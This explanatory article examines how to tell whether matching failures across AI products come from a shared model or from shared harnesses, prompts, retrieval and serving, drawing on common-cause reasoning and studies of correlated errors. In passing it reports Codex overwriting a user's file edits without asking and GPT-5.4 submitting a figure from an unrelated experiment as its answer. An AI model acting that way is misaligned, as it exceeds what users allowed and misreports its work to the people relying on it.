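# When several AI products fail alike: separating model faults from shared integration practices

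## Why a shared model is not the only explanation for a shared failure

Companies that offer AI products often rent or download a model from another organisation and build the rest of the product around it. Researchers call the resulting web of dependencies an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces one that links about 9,700 organisations. When many products depend on the same few suppliers, one supplier's fault can appear in several companies' products at once. A shared model is therefore an obvious explanation when products from different companies fail in the same way. It may well be the right one, but the companies often share other things too.

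Suppose an airline, a rail operator and a concert-ticket seller each run a support chatbot on the same model. All three chatbots begin telling customers that anyone can claim a full refund within 60 days of purchase, even after using the ticket. None of the companies has ever offered this. Knowing what happens between a customer's question and the chatbot's reply helps in working out where the rule comes from.

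### One request, from question to reply

A passenger asks an airline's chatbot for a partial refund on a flight she took to a funeral last week. Her message goes first to the harness, which some engineers call a scaffold. This software builds the model's input, runs its tool calls (requests to use another program, such as a booking database) and determines when to stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) adds that it stores the conversation, recovers from failures and controls what the model may do without asking. The airline controls its harness but may have written little of it, since many companies build theirs from an orchestration framework, a reusable library that other people maintain.

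The airline is the deployer: the company that builds a product on a model and offers or uses it. (The EU's AI Act splits this role, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, between a system provider and a deployer.)

The harness now assembles an input. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. The airline has written or copied these instructions. The harness then searches the airline's policy documents and adds the passages that seem to match the question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The airline chooses the documents, though a vendor may have decided how the search works.

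All of this text goes to the model service. The model itself is the trained weights, which are the numbers that training produces, along with the behaviour training gave them. Its developer controls these. The model service is the model as a provider or host runs it, including the serving software, hardware and number precision. The developer or a cloud company may run the service. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the serving software uses them to draw one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words are drawn, and another, called reasoning effort, controls how much a model reasons before it answers. If the airline sets neither, someone else's defaults apply.

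The model's reply returns to the harness, which may run a tool, send the model more input or pass the text on. At this point the airline may add human review, in which a person checks an output before it takes effect or reaches the public, but a live chat leaves little time for it. The passenger then reads the answer and may act on it. The airline's integration is everything it has put around the model service (harness, prompts, retrieval, settings and any human review).

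No one in this chain sees all of it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) examines a similar customer-service chatbot and points out that each party can generally observe and control only the components it manages. The airline can read its own prompts but not the host's serving code. A journalist who compares the three ticket companies sees only the replies.

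### The inference and its appeal

The argument under examination is short. Products A, B and C use one model, they fail alike, and therefore the model is at fault.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned that if a whole field built on one or a few models, their flaws could cause failures in everything downstream. Related work tests a "component sharing hypothesis", which *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises as the idea that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. The same reasoning extends to whole products, whose components also include the harness and the system prompt, which three companies might have copied from the same web page. The hypothesis therefore gives an analyst reason to look for something shared, but no reason to favour the model over the other components.

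Journalists can infer a common cause from little evidence. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* treats the support bots of Cursor, a coding tool, and Air Canada as one pattern, the failure of a system to recognise that it does not know the answer. Fortune also compared the two. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer in November 2022 that he could request a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, while its web page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so it may have run on a language model or served a scripted answer that nobody had updated. A description like "the chatbot made up a policy" is probably too loose to establish that the two cases are the same. Before asking why two failures are alike, an analyst needs a failure signature,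 a description precise enough to decide whether they are the same.

### Common causes and confounders

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the general form of the problem in a 1956 book. His common cause principle applies when two events, X and Y, occur together more often than they would if they were independent (P(X and Y) > P(X) × P(Y)). If neither causes the other, then according to the principle some earlier factor Z causes both. Z must also account for the whole correlation, so once we know whether Z occurred, learning whether X occurred doesn't change the probability of Y. Formally, P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z), and the same holds when Z is absent.

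The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version of Reichenbach's example, in which the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre troupe tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. Yet when both are ill on a particular night, the probability that the food was tainted is only about 88%, because sometimes each falls ill for a separate reason. The principle therefore supports a common cause for the overall pattern but leaves open what caused any single coincidence. Similarly, the airline's chatbot may have gone wrong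 on a given day because of an old policy page that only the airline had.

The principle also does not identify which shared factor is responsible. There may be more than one, and according to the encyclopedia entry, when two common causes operate, holding one of them fixed leaves a correlation due to the other. A rough check is therefore to compare only products that use the suspect model. If false refund rules are more common among products on one orchestration framework than on another, the model is not the only shared cause.

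A confounder is a factor that is associated with the suspected cause and also affects the outcome. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of cigarette lighters. People who carry lighters may have more strokes, but only because they are more likely to smoke. The same could happen if the three ticket companies all started from one chatbot template with a preselected model and a system prompt whose sample answer mentions 60 days. Every company that used the template would have both the model and the failure, but the prompt would have caused the failure. The model, like the lighter, would only be associated with the outcome.

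An analyst who spots the template first, and doesn't check which model it preselects, may just as easily make the reverse mistake and blame the template for behavior the model learned in training. The analyst can't tell the two causes apart from these three products alone, because all three use both the model and the template. That requires cases of each model with and without the template.

### The rival explanations

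The model may be at fault. Perhaps its training data included thousands of shop pages with 60-day refund terms, and when a company's documents don't specify refund terms, the model gives the most common terms from that data. In that case, no deployer introduced the fault, and it could appear in any product built on the model.

Products that share a model can also fail alike because the service hosting it is faulty, even if the weights are sound. Every product on that host is then at risk. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of failures reported by users of open-source models, documents several kinds of fault outside the weights. Among 239 reports of incorrect functionality, the most common causes were in the software environment and the configuration. A further 17.2% came from defects in text processing, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments a model reads.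 Many of these faults arose in users' own set-ups, so the proportions may not hold for a commercial host.

A shared integration can also produce matching failures, sometimes without any model error. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, records a case in which the model responded with a command to scroll down by five wheel clicks and the harness scrolled up by 600. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) is more directly relevant because it ran models from different companies in the same harnesses. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-122B, 25 of the 26 failures under the two more complex harnesses were format violations in which the models added explanatory prose where the harness required a bare answer. Both models contributed to these failures, but it took the more complex harnesses to bring them out.

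*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between a single model's errors on different benchmark questions when its answers were drawn independently. A link appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Benchmark questions are not products, so this is evidence by analogy, but in this study shared prompts linked errors when the shared model alone did not.

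Some inputs are hard for any system. If refund documents are ambiguous about bereavement, three unrelated chatbots may misread them in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that even different models agree on wrong answers more often than chance predicts.

There may also be less of a pattern than there seems. A journalist who has found false refund rules in two products built on the same model will probably look for a third case among that model's other customers and miss the cases on rival models. Public records have a similar bias. Cen and colleagues started their searches from 36 large model providers, and they caution that coverage is densest around such companies and that public documents omit private deals. People who rely on such records will likely learn that three products share a model well before they learn that the products share a template. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites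 the philosopher Elliott Sober's observation that Venetian sea levels and London bread prices have both risen for centuries without any apparent common cause. Similarly, complaints about three chatbots may rise together only because all three are gaining users.

A failure may require a particular model and a particular integration together. Statisticians call an effect that depends on such a combination an interaction. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from four agent projects. It classed 255 of them, or 8.4%, as failures that depended on both a specific model response and how the surrounding software, or harness, handled it. In one, a program built with the LangChain framework expected replies with markers such as "Action:", but the model returned an ordinary conversational sentence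 and the program crashed. The sentence was harmless in itself, and a model that supplied the markers would not have triggered the crash. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled tests that changing the harness can reverse which of two models performs better.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an analyst asked the airline's chatbot the same refund questions twice more, once with a new model in the old integration and once with the old model in a new integration. The table gives the simplest prediction of each explanation.

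| Source of the false refund rule | New model, old integration | Old model, new integration |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Rule disappears | Rule persists |
| Model service | Rule disappears if the new model runs on a different service | Rule persists if the service stays the same |
| Shared integration | Rule persists | Rule disappears |
| Hard inputs | Rule persists | Rule persists |
| Selective reporting | No marked change; the rule was no commoner here than elsewhere | No marked change |
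| Model and integration together | Rule disappears | Rule disappears |

These predictions are about rates, so if the chatbot gives the false rule to one customer in five, a handful of correct replies after a change means little. Changing the model usually also changes the service that runs it, so a change of model alone cannot show whether the fault is in the weights or the serving. Running the old weights on another host can help separate the two.

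Replacing the integration or the model can make a failure disappear even if the replaced part didn't cause it. For example, a new integration might instruct the model to quote refund terms only from company documents. The product would stop stating a false refund rule, but the model would still tend to make one up, and the failure could return in the next product without that instruction. Similarly, a more capable model might ignore a misleading line in the old system prompt, which would hide an integration fault. A failure that persists after the model is replaced may still be a model fault, because the new model may have learned the same habit from similar data. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more on their errors, on the two large question sets they analysed, so a model from the same company is a poor replacement for this test.

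### Who can fix it, and for how many products

The customer's claim can be settled before anyone diagnoses the fault. The Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's, and ordered it to pay $812.02 without establishing how the chatbot worked. Repair, however, depends on the diagnosis. Only the developer can correct the weights of a model it keeps closed, and that correction helps every product that adopts the new version, including those whose failures nobody has reported. The maintainers of an orchestration framework can correct it for every deployer that installs the update, whichever model the deployer uses. Nobody maintains a copied system prompt for all its users, so each company must find and edit its own copy. If the airline changes models when the fault is in its prompt, it pays for the change and the fault remains.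 Rewriting the prompt to suppress a fault in the model may help the airline, but the rail operator's customers will still receive the false rule.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, argue that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy that would let the parties isolate a failure and correct it easily. The bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied support this. Of the 255 cases, users proposed a change to the harness or complained about it in 168. Developers merged a harness fix in 62, attributed the failure to the model in 39, and joined the discussion without settling where a repair belonged in 116. One user reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had overwritten their edits to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer answered that the team had tried this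 and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

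## Define the failure and count the independent cases

A usable signature for the refund chatbots gives the question that triggers the failure, the wrong reply, and the fact that makes it wrong. In this case, a customer asks about returning a used ticket, and the chatbot replies that anyone can claim a full refund within 60 days of purchase, which the company has never offered. A signature such as "the chatbot made something up" is too broad, because it would fit almost any product built on a language model. The analyst also has to decide how to classify borderline replies. "About two months" is probably the same failure, while "30 days" is a different one under this wording. Anyone who already suspects the model will be tempted to stretch the definition to fit products built on it, so it helps to write these decisions down early and have a second person sort a sample of replies without knowing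 which model produced them.

The failure signature should leave out the cause. Writing that the chatbot "hallucinated" a refund rule implies that the model invented it, but the chatbot may have repeated a sample answer from its prompt.

Software faults can have exact signatures. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of one program, part of which decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions measured the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle. The signature, which anyone can test for in a new program, is that the program rejects three such points even though they fit inside a circle of the given radius.

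Matching errors are stronger evidence of a shared source when there were more ways to be wrong. Refund periods tend to be round numbers. If each chatbot picked independently and with equal probability from 14, 30, 60 and 90 days, two chatbots that had both invented a period would agree a quarter of the time. But suppose all three also send customers to a "Meridian Refund Desk", which does not exist. Three chatbots are unlikely to invent that name independently, so the likely sources narrow to the model and two sources outside it, a text that the companies copied and a document that all three retrieve. Unrelated models may also favour the same invented names, so asking a few of them the same question would help show whether the phrase is distinctive.

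### From reports to cases

Suppose the analyst collects eleven reports of the 60-day rule. Five concern the airline, two the rail operator and one the concert-ticket seller. The other three each concern a different hotel chain, but one vendor built all three chains' chatbots. The reports therefore cover six products built by four separate teams, which makes four independent cases.

Resellers are harder to spot, since a company may offer another company's system under its own name. Kim and colleagues found a possible case in Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. On questions both models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, yet the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which probably builds on the other, agreed 97% of the time. An analyst can compare two products this way, using a few hundred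 questions unrelated to the failure. Products built separately on the same model will also agree often, so the analyst needs a pair known to be separate as a baseline.

One supplier can account for many deployments. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of HireVue, a hiring-software vendor with 700 client companies. If its tool wrongly rejected the same applicant everywhere, the applicant would have lost 700 chances of a job, but an analyst looking for the cause might have only one independent case. The vendor may also customise its tool for each client, which would make some of the deployments partly separate. An analyst should count products separately if they share only a model and different people built the rest, because merging them would assume that the model caused the failure.

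Four failures would be a striking pattern among five products but might mean nothing among 80, so the analyst also needs to know how many products did not fail. Public reports cannot supply this number, because people don't report chatbots that quote the policy correctly, and human review removes some errors before anyone outside the company sees them. The analyst can instead list ticket sellers' chatbots before looking for failures, include some that run on other models, and ask each the same question in ten separate conversations. If a chatbot fails one time in five, ten conversations have about an 89% chance of showing the failure at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The analyst should record a product that passes as "no failure in ten attempts", since it may still have the fault.

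### What incident databases record about cause

Public databases are a convenient source of candidate cases. The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, collects reports of alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a survey of such sources, describes three kinds of entry: an incident is an alleged harm or near miss, an issue is a harm that might occur, and a variant is a similar event involving the same systems. A variant therefore usually adds a report to an existing case. Other collections use different definitions, which makes their totals hard to compare. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition covers only harm that has happened, while the AIAAIC Repository includes events that could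 cause harm.

Of the classification schemes for AIID entries, the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is the one that deals with technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for people who have only press reports to go on. An annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault may have led to the harm. Each label is marked either "known", meaning near certainty, or "potential", meaning "above-average degrees of certainty", which is roughly more likely than not. In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 48.68% of the labels were "known" and 51.32% "potential". These figures include labels for a system's purpose, which is nearly always clear from the reports, so the causes were probably less certain than the overall split suggests.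 Annotators gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes.

Matching GMF labels are not necessarily evidence of a shared cause. To label a new incident, the annotator looks up earlier incidents in which the system had the same purpose and uses their labels as a guide. Two refund chatbot failures might therefore be assigned the same cause because the annotator used the first to classify the second. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a database, but it makes the labels depend on one another. Coverage is also incomplete, since nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

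One open problem listed in the same review is how to count a harm that one model spreads across many separate deployments. The review also raises the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. There may be no single right answer. A regulator estimating harm would want to know about every affected customer at all three hotel chains, while someone looking for the cause has one vendor to investigate. A record that keeps reports, products and suppliers in separate columns can serve both.

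### How much coincidence to expect

Some products will fail together even if they share nothing. Suppose ten independent products answer the same 1,000 questions, and each fails 5% of them. The probability that none fails a given question is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.5987. The probabilities that exactly one and exactly two fail are 0.3151 and 0.0746. That leaves a probability of about 0.012 that three or more fail, so we should expect this on about 12 of the 1,000 questions.

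This assumes all the questions are equally hard. Suppose 100 of them are hard, with a failure rate of 41%, and the other 900 are easy, with a failure rate of 1%. Each product still fails on 5% of the questions, because (100 × 0.41 + 900 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 0.05.

| Questions | Each product's failure rate | Chance that three or more of ten fail | Expected number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of equal difficulty | 5% | 1.2% | about 12 |
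| 100 hard | 41% | 85% | about 85 |
| 900 easy | 1% | 0.01% | about 0.1 |

An analyst who knew only the 5% average would expect 12 joint failures, find 85, and wrongly conclude that the products shared something besides the questions.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general case. They wanted to know how far engineers could improve reliability by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programs, out of all those that programmers might write for the task, that fail on input x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

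P(both fail) = p² + σ²,

where p is the average of θ and σ² is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, σ² is zero and the failures are independent. Any difference in difficulty adds joint failures on average, although a particular pair of programs may happen to fail on different inputs. In the example above p² is 0.0025 and σ² is 0.0144, so two products fail together on about 17 questions in 1,000, where independence would give 2.5.

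Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty unlikely in most applications. They also pointed out that rare failures are not necessarily independent. In one of their hypothetical cases, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 runs. A vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, but would reduce them more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs failed independently.

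### Independently written programs

In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Once a version had passed 200 trial inputs, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of the version's 241 results for an input differed from a trusted reference program's, or when it hit an error such as the square root of a negative number.

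The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. A shared teacher doesn't explain this, because the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. The students were free to use the same textbooks, though, and they gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest.

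Some of the shared faults rarely made programs fail on the same input. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Another shared fault caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in a second. An analyst who requires two chatbots to fail on exactly the same questions will probably miss a common cause of this kind.

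Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five coding harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial inputs. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Where both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same harness and 55% of pairs from different harnesses. Most of the harnesses ran only their own company's models, so programs from different harnesses usually came from different models too, yet they often failed on the same inputs.

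The 429 joint failures are not independent. The count was 419 within each programming language alone, which suggests that most of the total comes from one set of inputs and one mistake, the wrong circle. That mistake may have come from the specification all the programs shared or from similarities in the models' training data, and this experiment cannot separate the two. Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to ambiguous wording about angles in the original specification. Knight and Leveson had believed that ambiguity caused none of the common faults in their own experiment.

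### Errors that different models share

Multiple-choice tests can show whether models choose the same wrong answer, which is closer to a failure signature than both being wrong. On a set of questions with three wrong options each, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

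Newer studies also find that different models make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. When we average estimates from N sources whose errors have correlation r, they are worth about N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent sources, so 30 models at 0.591 are worth only 1.65. Shared prompts also contributed to correlated errors. Some models were run with different versions of the prompt, and for one of them, Qwen3-8B, errors within a run correlated at up to 0.65. That correlation almost disappeared when the researchers measured each error against the average for its own run.

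Average correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all were wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise figures. The gap remained with only one model from each provider's family. Only 16 such questions appeared in one set and six in the other, so the gap's exact size is uncertain.

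The choice of baseline affects whether any of this shows that the models themselves are alike. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. The original baseline treats all wrong options as equally attractive, whereas the new one allows for differences in how hard questions are and how appealing wrong options are. With the new baseline, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. As in the calculation with 100 hard questions, models can look linked because they all do badly on the same questions.

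However, researchers have to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, almost no correlation was left because the statistical method had classed whatever those models got wrong as hard. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise choosing baselines on theoretical grounds, including a varied set of models and checking whether the conclusion holds under each reasonable baseline. For one of their two question sets, they could not tell whether the models were really similar or the questions were just hard. In the other, which included many open models, they found clusters that seemed to follow the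 models' developers and families, and concluded that some of the similarity was real.

For the refund chatbots, the analyst should judge a question's difficulty from products that share neither the suspect model nor the suspect template. If every product in the comparison runs on the same model, a fault in that model will make refund questions look hard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind. Each model answers every question five times, and the expected agreement between two models' wrong answers on a question is based on how often the other models' wrong answers match.

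### Does sharing a component increase joint failure?

*Picking on the Same Person* tested the component-sharing hypothesis by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means these shared failures are no more common than independence predicts. A higher ratio alone cannot identify a shared component. In the example with hard and easy questions, two products that share nothing would have a ratio of about 6.8 (0.0169 / 0.0025). The experiments therefore compared systems with more sharing to systems with less.

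To test the effect of shared training data, the researchers trained some sets of models on the same records and others on separate records from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. In some runs, though, models trained on separate records did so just as often.

Sharing a model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of faces, systems built on the image model CLIP had less joint failure than systems trained from scratch on the face data alone, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suspected that the systems without CLIP had all picked up the same quirks of that smaller dataset. With text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa in three ways. Joint failure was highest when they left the model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. It was lower, and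 about the same, for the other two methods, although one changed all of the model's parameters and the other less than 0.1%. These experiments did not cover prompts and retrieval, which most chatbot deployers now use to adapt a model. The results are still a reason to examine how each company adapted a shared model before blaming the model itself.

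## Check for shared orchestration code and copied prompts

The airline, the rail operator and the concert-ticket seller all use the suspect model, but their engineers may also have installed the same orchestration framework or started from the same system prompt. An analyst with access to the companies' files can check this fairly quickly, since code and prompts are text. It is harder to show that the shared code or prompt could have produced the 60-day rule and is less common among companies without the failure.

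### How a harness causes failures

In a long conversation, the harness may have to shorten the text it sends to the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this step, compaction, as replacing the working history with a shorter version to keep a run within its size limit. Suppose a passenger mentions early on that she has already travelled, and the harness leaves this out of its summary. The model may then correctly describe the refund for an unused ticket, even though she isn't eligible for it. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes six kinds of compaction error, including critical omissions, distorted facts and lost progress. To the passenger, any of these can look like the model forgetting things or making them up.

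The guide to coding agents advises blaming compaction only when the saved record of the run supports that explanation, because a tool may have timed out or the agent may have failed to use evidence it still had. For the passenger's conversation, that means checking whether the fact about her journey was still in the input when the model answered wrongly.

Compaction affects models differently. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about data, GPT-5.4 scored 6.4 points higher with compaction on one benchmark. But in a weaker group of agents, which tended to stop too early, compaction raised the share of runs that became long and repetitive from 11% to 23%. A failure soon after a compaction is only weak evidence that compaction caused it. *When the harness decides success* (2026) found that in one configuration, 3.4% of model calls returned nothing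 usable in the five steps after a compaction, compared with 1.3% at other times. However, those steps also tend to come later in a run, and a second configuration showed no such pattern. The paper describes the result as only a lead.

The harness also gives the model a list of the tools it can use. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the model relies on this text to choose a tool. A framework might describe its document search as "finds the refund rules for any ticket", which could lead a model to treat an expired promotion as current policy. If the description includes a sample query about 60-day refunds, the false rule is in the model's input before the search runs. Every company that keeps the framework's wording has the same problem, and none of them will find it in their system prompt file.

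A poor match between a model and a harness's tools can greatly lower the model's score. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were between 5.0 and 9.5 points apart on a 100-point scale. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. The researchers traced two breakdowns in Qwen's runs, one in choosing tools and the other in resuming work after it regained access to them. Someone who had seen Qwen only in Goose would probably have concluded that it was a bad model.

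Harnesses also often require replies in a fixed format. AgentVerse, a method in which several model instances work together, first asks a model to list a set number of agents in a particular layout. When *MASLab* (2025) ran it with Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, formatting errors accounted for 53% of the incorrect outputs on one set of questions and 57% on another. The model is old and fairly small, and newer ones may follow such formats more reliably.

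Retries can also cause problems. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system whose code kept retrying after a tool returned malformed data. The code didn't lengthen the delay between attempts or classify the error as one it shouldn't retry, and the loop ran up $2,400 in charges over one weekend. Retrying can also hide a model fault. If the rail operator's harness rejects any reply that contradicts company policy and asks the model again, customers may never see the 60-day rule, even though the model produces it as often as it does for the airline.

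### The same harness on different models

If a harness causes a behaviour, models from different developers should show it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a test using CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent has to run the code behind a published research paper and report particular results. Some of these results appear both in the code's text output and in a figure, so an agent can take the answer from the text or from an image of the figure.

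The researchers ran three models in both CORE-Agent, an open-source harness, and the harness made by each model's developer (Claude Code for Anthropic's Opus models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's GPT-5.4). The table gives the share of answers that came from an image.

| Model | Developer's own harness | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 3% | 62% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 56% |

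All three models read images far more often in CORE-Agent, including GPT-5.4, which comes from a different company than Opus 4.5. An analyst who had seen only Opus 4.5 in several products built on CORE-Agent might have mistaken this for a habit of the model.

Other conditions also differed between the harnesses. CORE-Agent had one retry and up to five hours and 200 steps per task, while the others had three retries and 45 minutes. Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Reasoning settings are a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4, which ran at medium effort in CORE-Agent and at several levels, including medium, in Codex CLI. The comparison therefore points to the harness and the way the researchers ran it, but doesn't identify which part of either was responsible.

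When the code had run cleanly, answers taken from images were right 93% of the time. They were right only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code or given up and then turned to an image. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these fallbacks. But results varied widely by model. In the same harness, Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks, while GPT-5.4 failed 19. GPT-5.4 passed each of those 19 in at least one other harness, so they were within its ability.

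One task shows how a harness fault can stay hidden. In CORE-Agent, the links to the paper's data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 noticed this, recreated the links and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 found an empty folder, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a figure from a different experiment. An analyst who saw only the two answers would have blamed the error entirely on GPT-5.4.

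Stopping rules also affected the results. On another task, CORE-Agent's output format ended GPT-5.4's run before the intended analysis had started. On the task where CORE-Agent had broken links, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code fixed a separate bug and calculated the correct value, but the 45 minutes ran out before it could submit the answer.

Some behaviour did depend on the model. On one task, Opus 4.6 calculated 0.4929241 in three different harnesses and each time submitted 0.493, the rounded value in the figure's legend. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, both running in OpenCode, took the value directly from the code's output. Yao and colleagues report a similar case from a task about reviewing expense claims against a policy, which they ran once with each combination of ten models and seven harnesses. In 21 of the 70 runs, the model failed to cite an exception that applied to a missing receipt. The omission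 occurred in all seven harnesses but with only six of the ten models. With one run per combination, a few of these results may be chance, but the pattern is much easier to explain by differences between models than by differences between harnesses.

### What failure studies attribute to design

Benchmarks can show that a harness is capable of causing failures, but not how often it does so in working products. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the incidents by where each failure began.

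| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration (data passing between components) | 24 | 16.0% |

The figures don't show that about four-fifths of AI failures have nothing to do with the model. The researchers accepted only incidents with a documented root cause, in systems with at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components. Engineers can document a retry loop in their own code more easily than a fault in weights they can't inspect, so the sample probably overrepresents causes outside the model. The open-source reports also come disproportionately from two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The generation category includes invented answers that followed from poor search results, so it doesn't count only model faults.

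The paper also reports an experiment that changed the design but kept the same models. The researchers built a test system on LangGraph, an orchestration framework, with two models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B). They introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had identified, and ran 100 trials of each with and without various protections. One protection was a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a component after five failures in 30 seconds and returns a prepared response instead. It reduced the average number of components that a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4, so design can make a large difference to how far a fault spreads. But because the researchers planted the faults themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often design is the original cause.

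In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several model instances take different roles and pass work to one another. They closely examined 150 records of such systems at work and identified 14 types of failure, then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. Human annotators agreed well on the labels (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). According to Meiklejohn's summary in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026), the most common types were repeating a step (15.7%), taking actions that didn't match the stated reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%).

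These labels describe what happened, but most don't identify the cause. An agent may repeat a step because the harness dropped the record of it, or because the model ignored that record. The labels are a useful starting point for a failure signature, but two systems with the same label could need different repairs.

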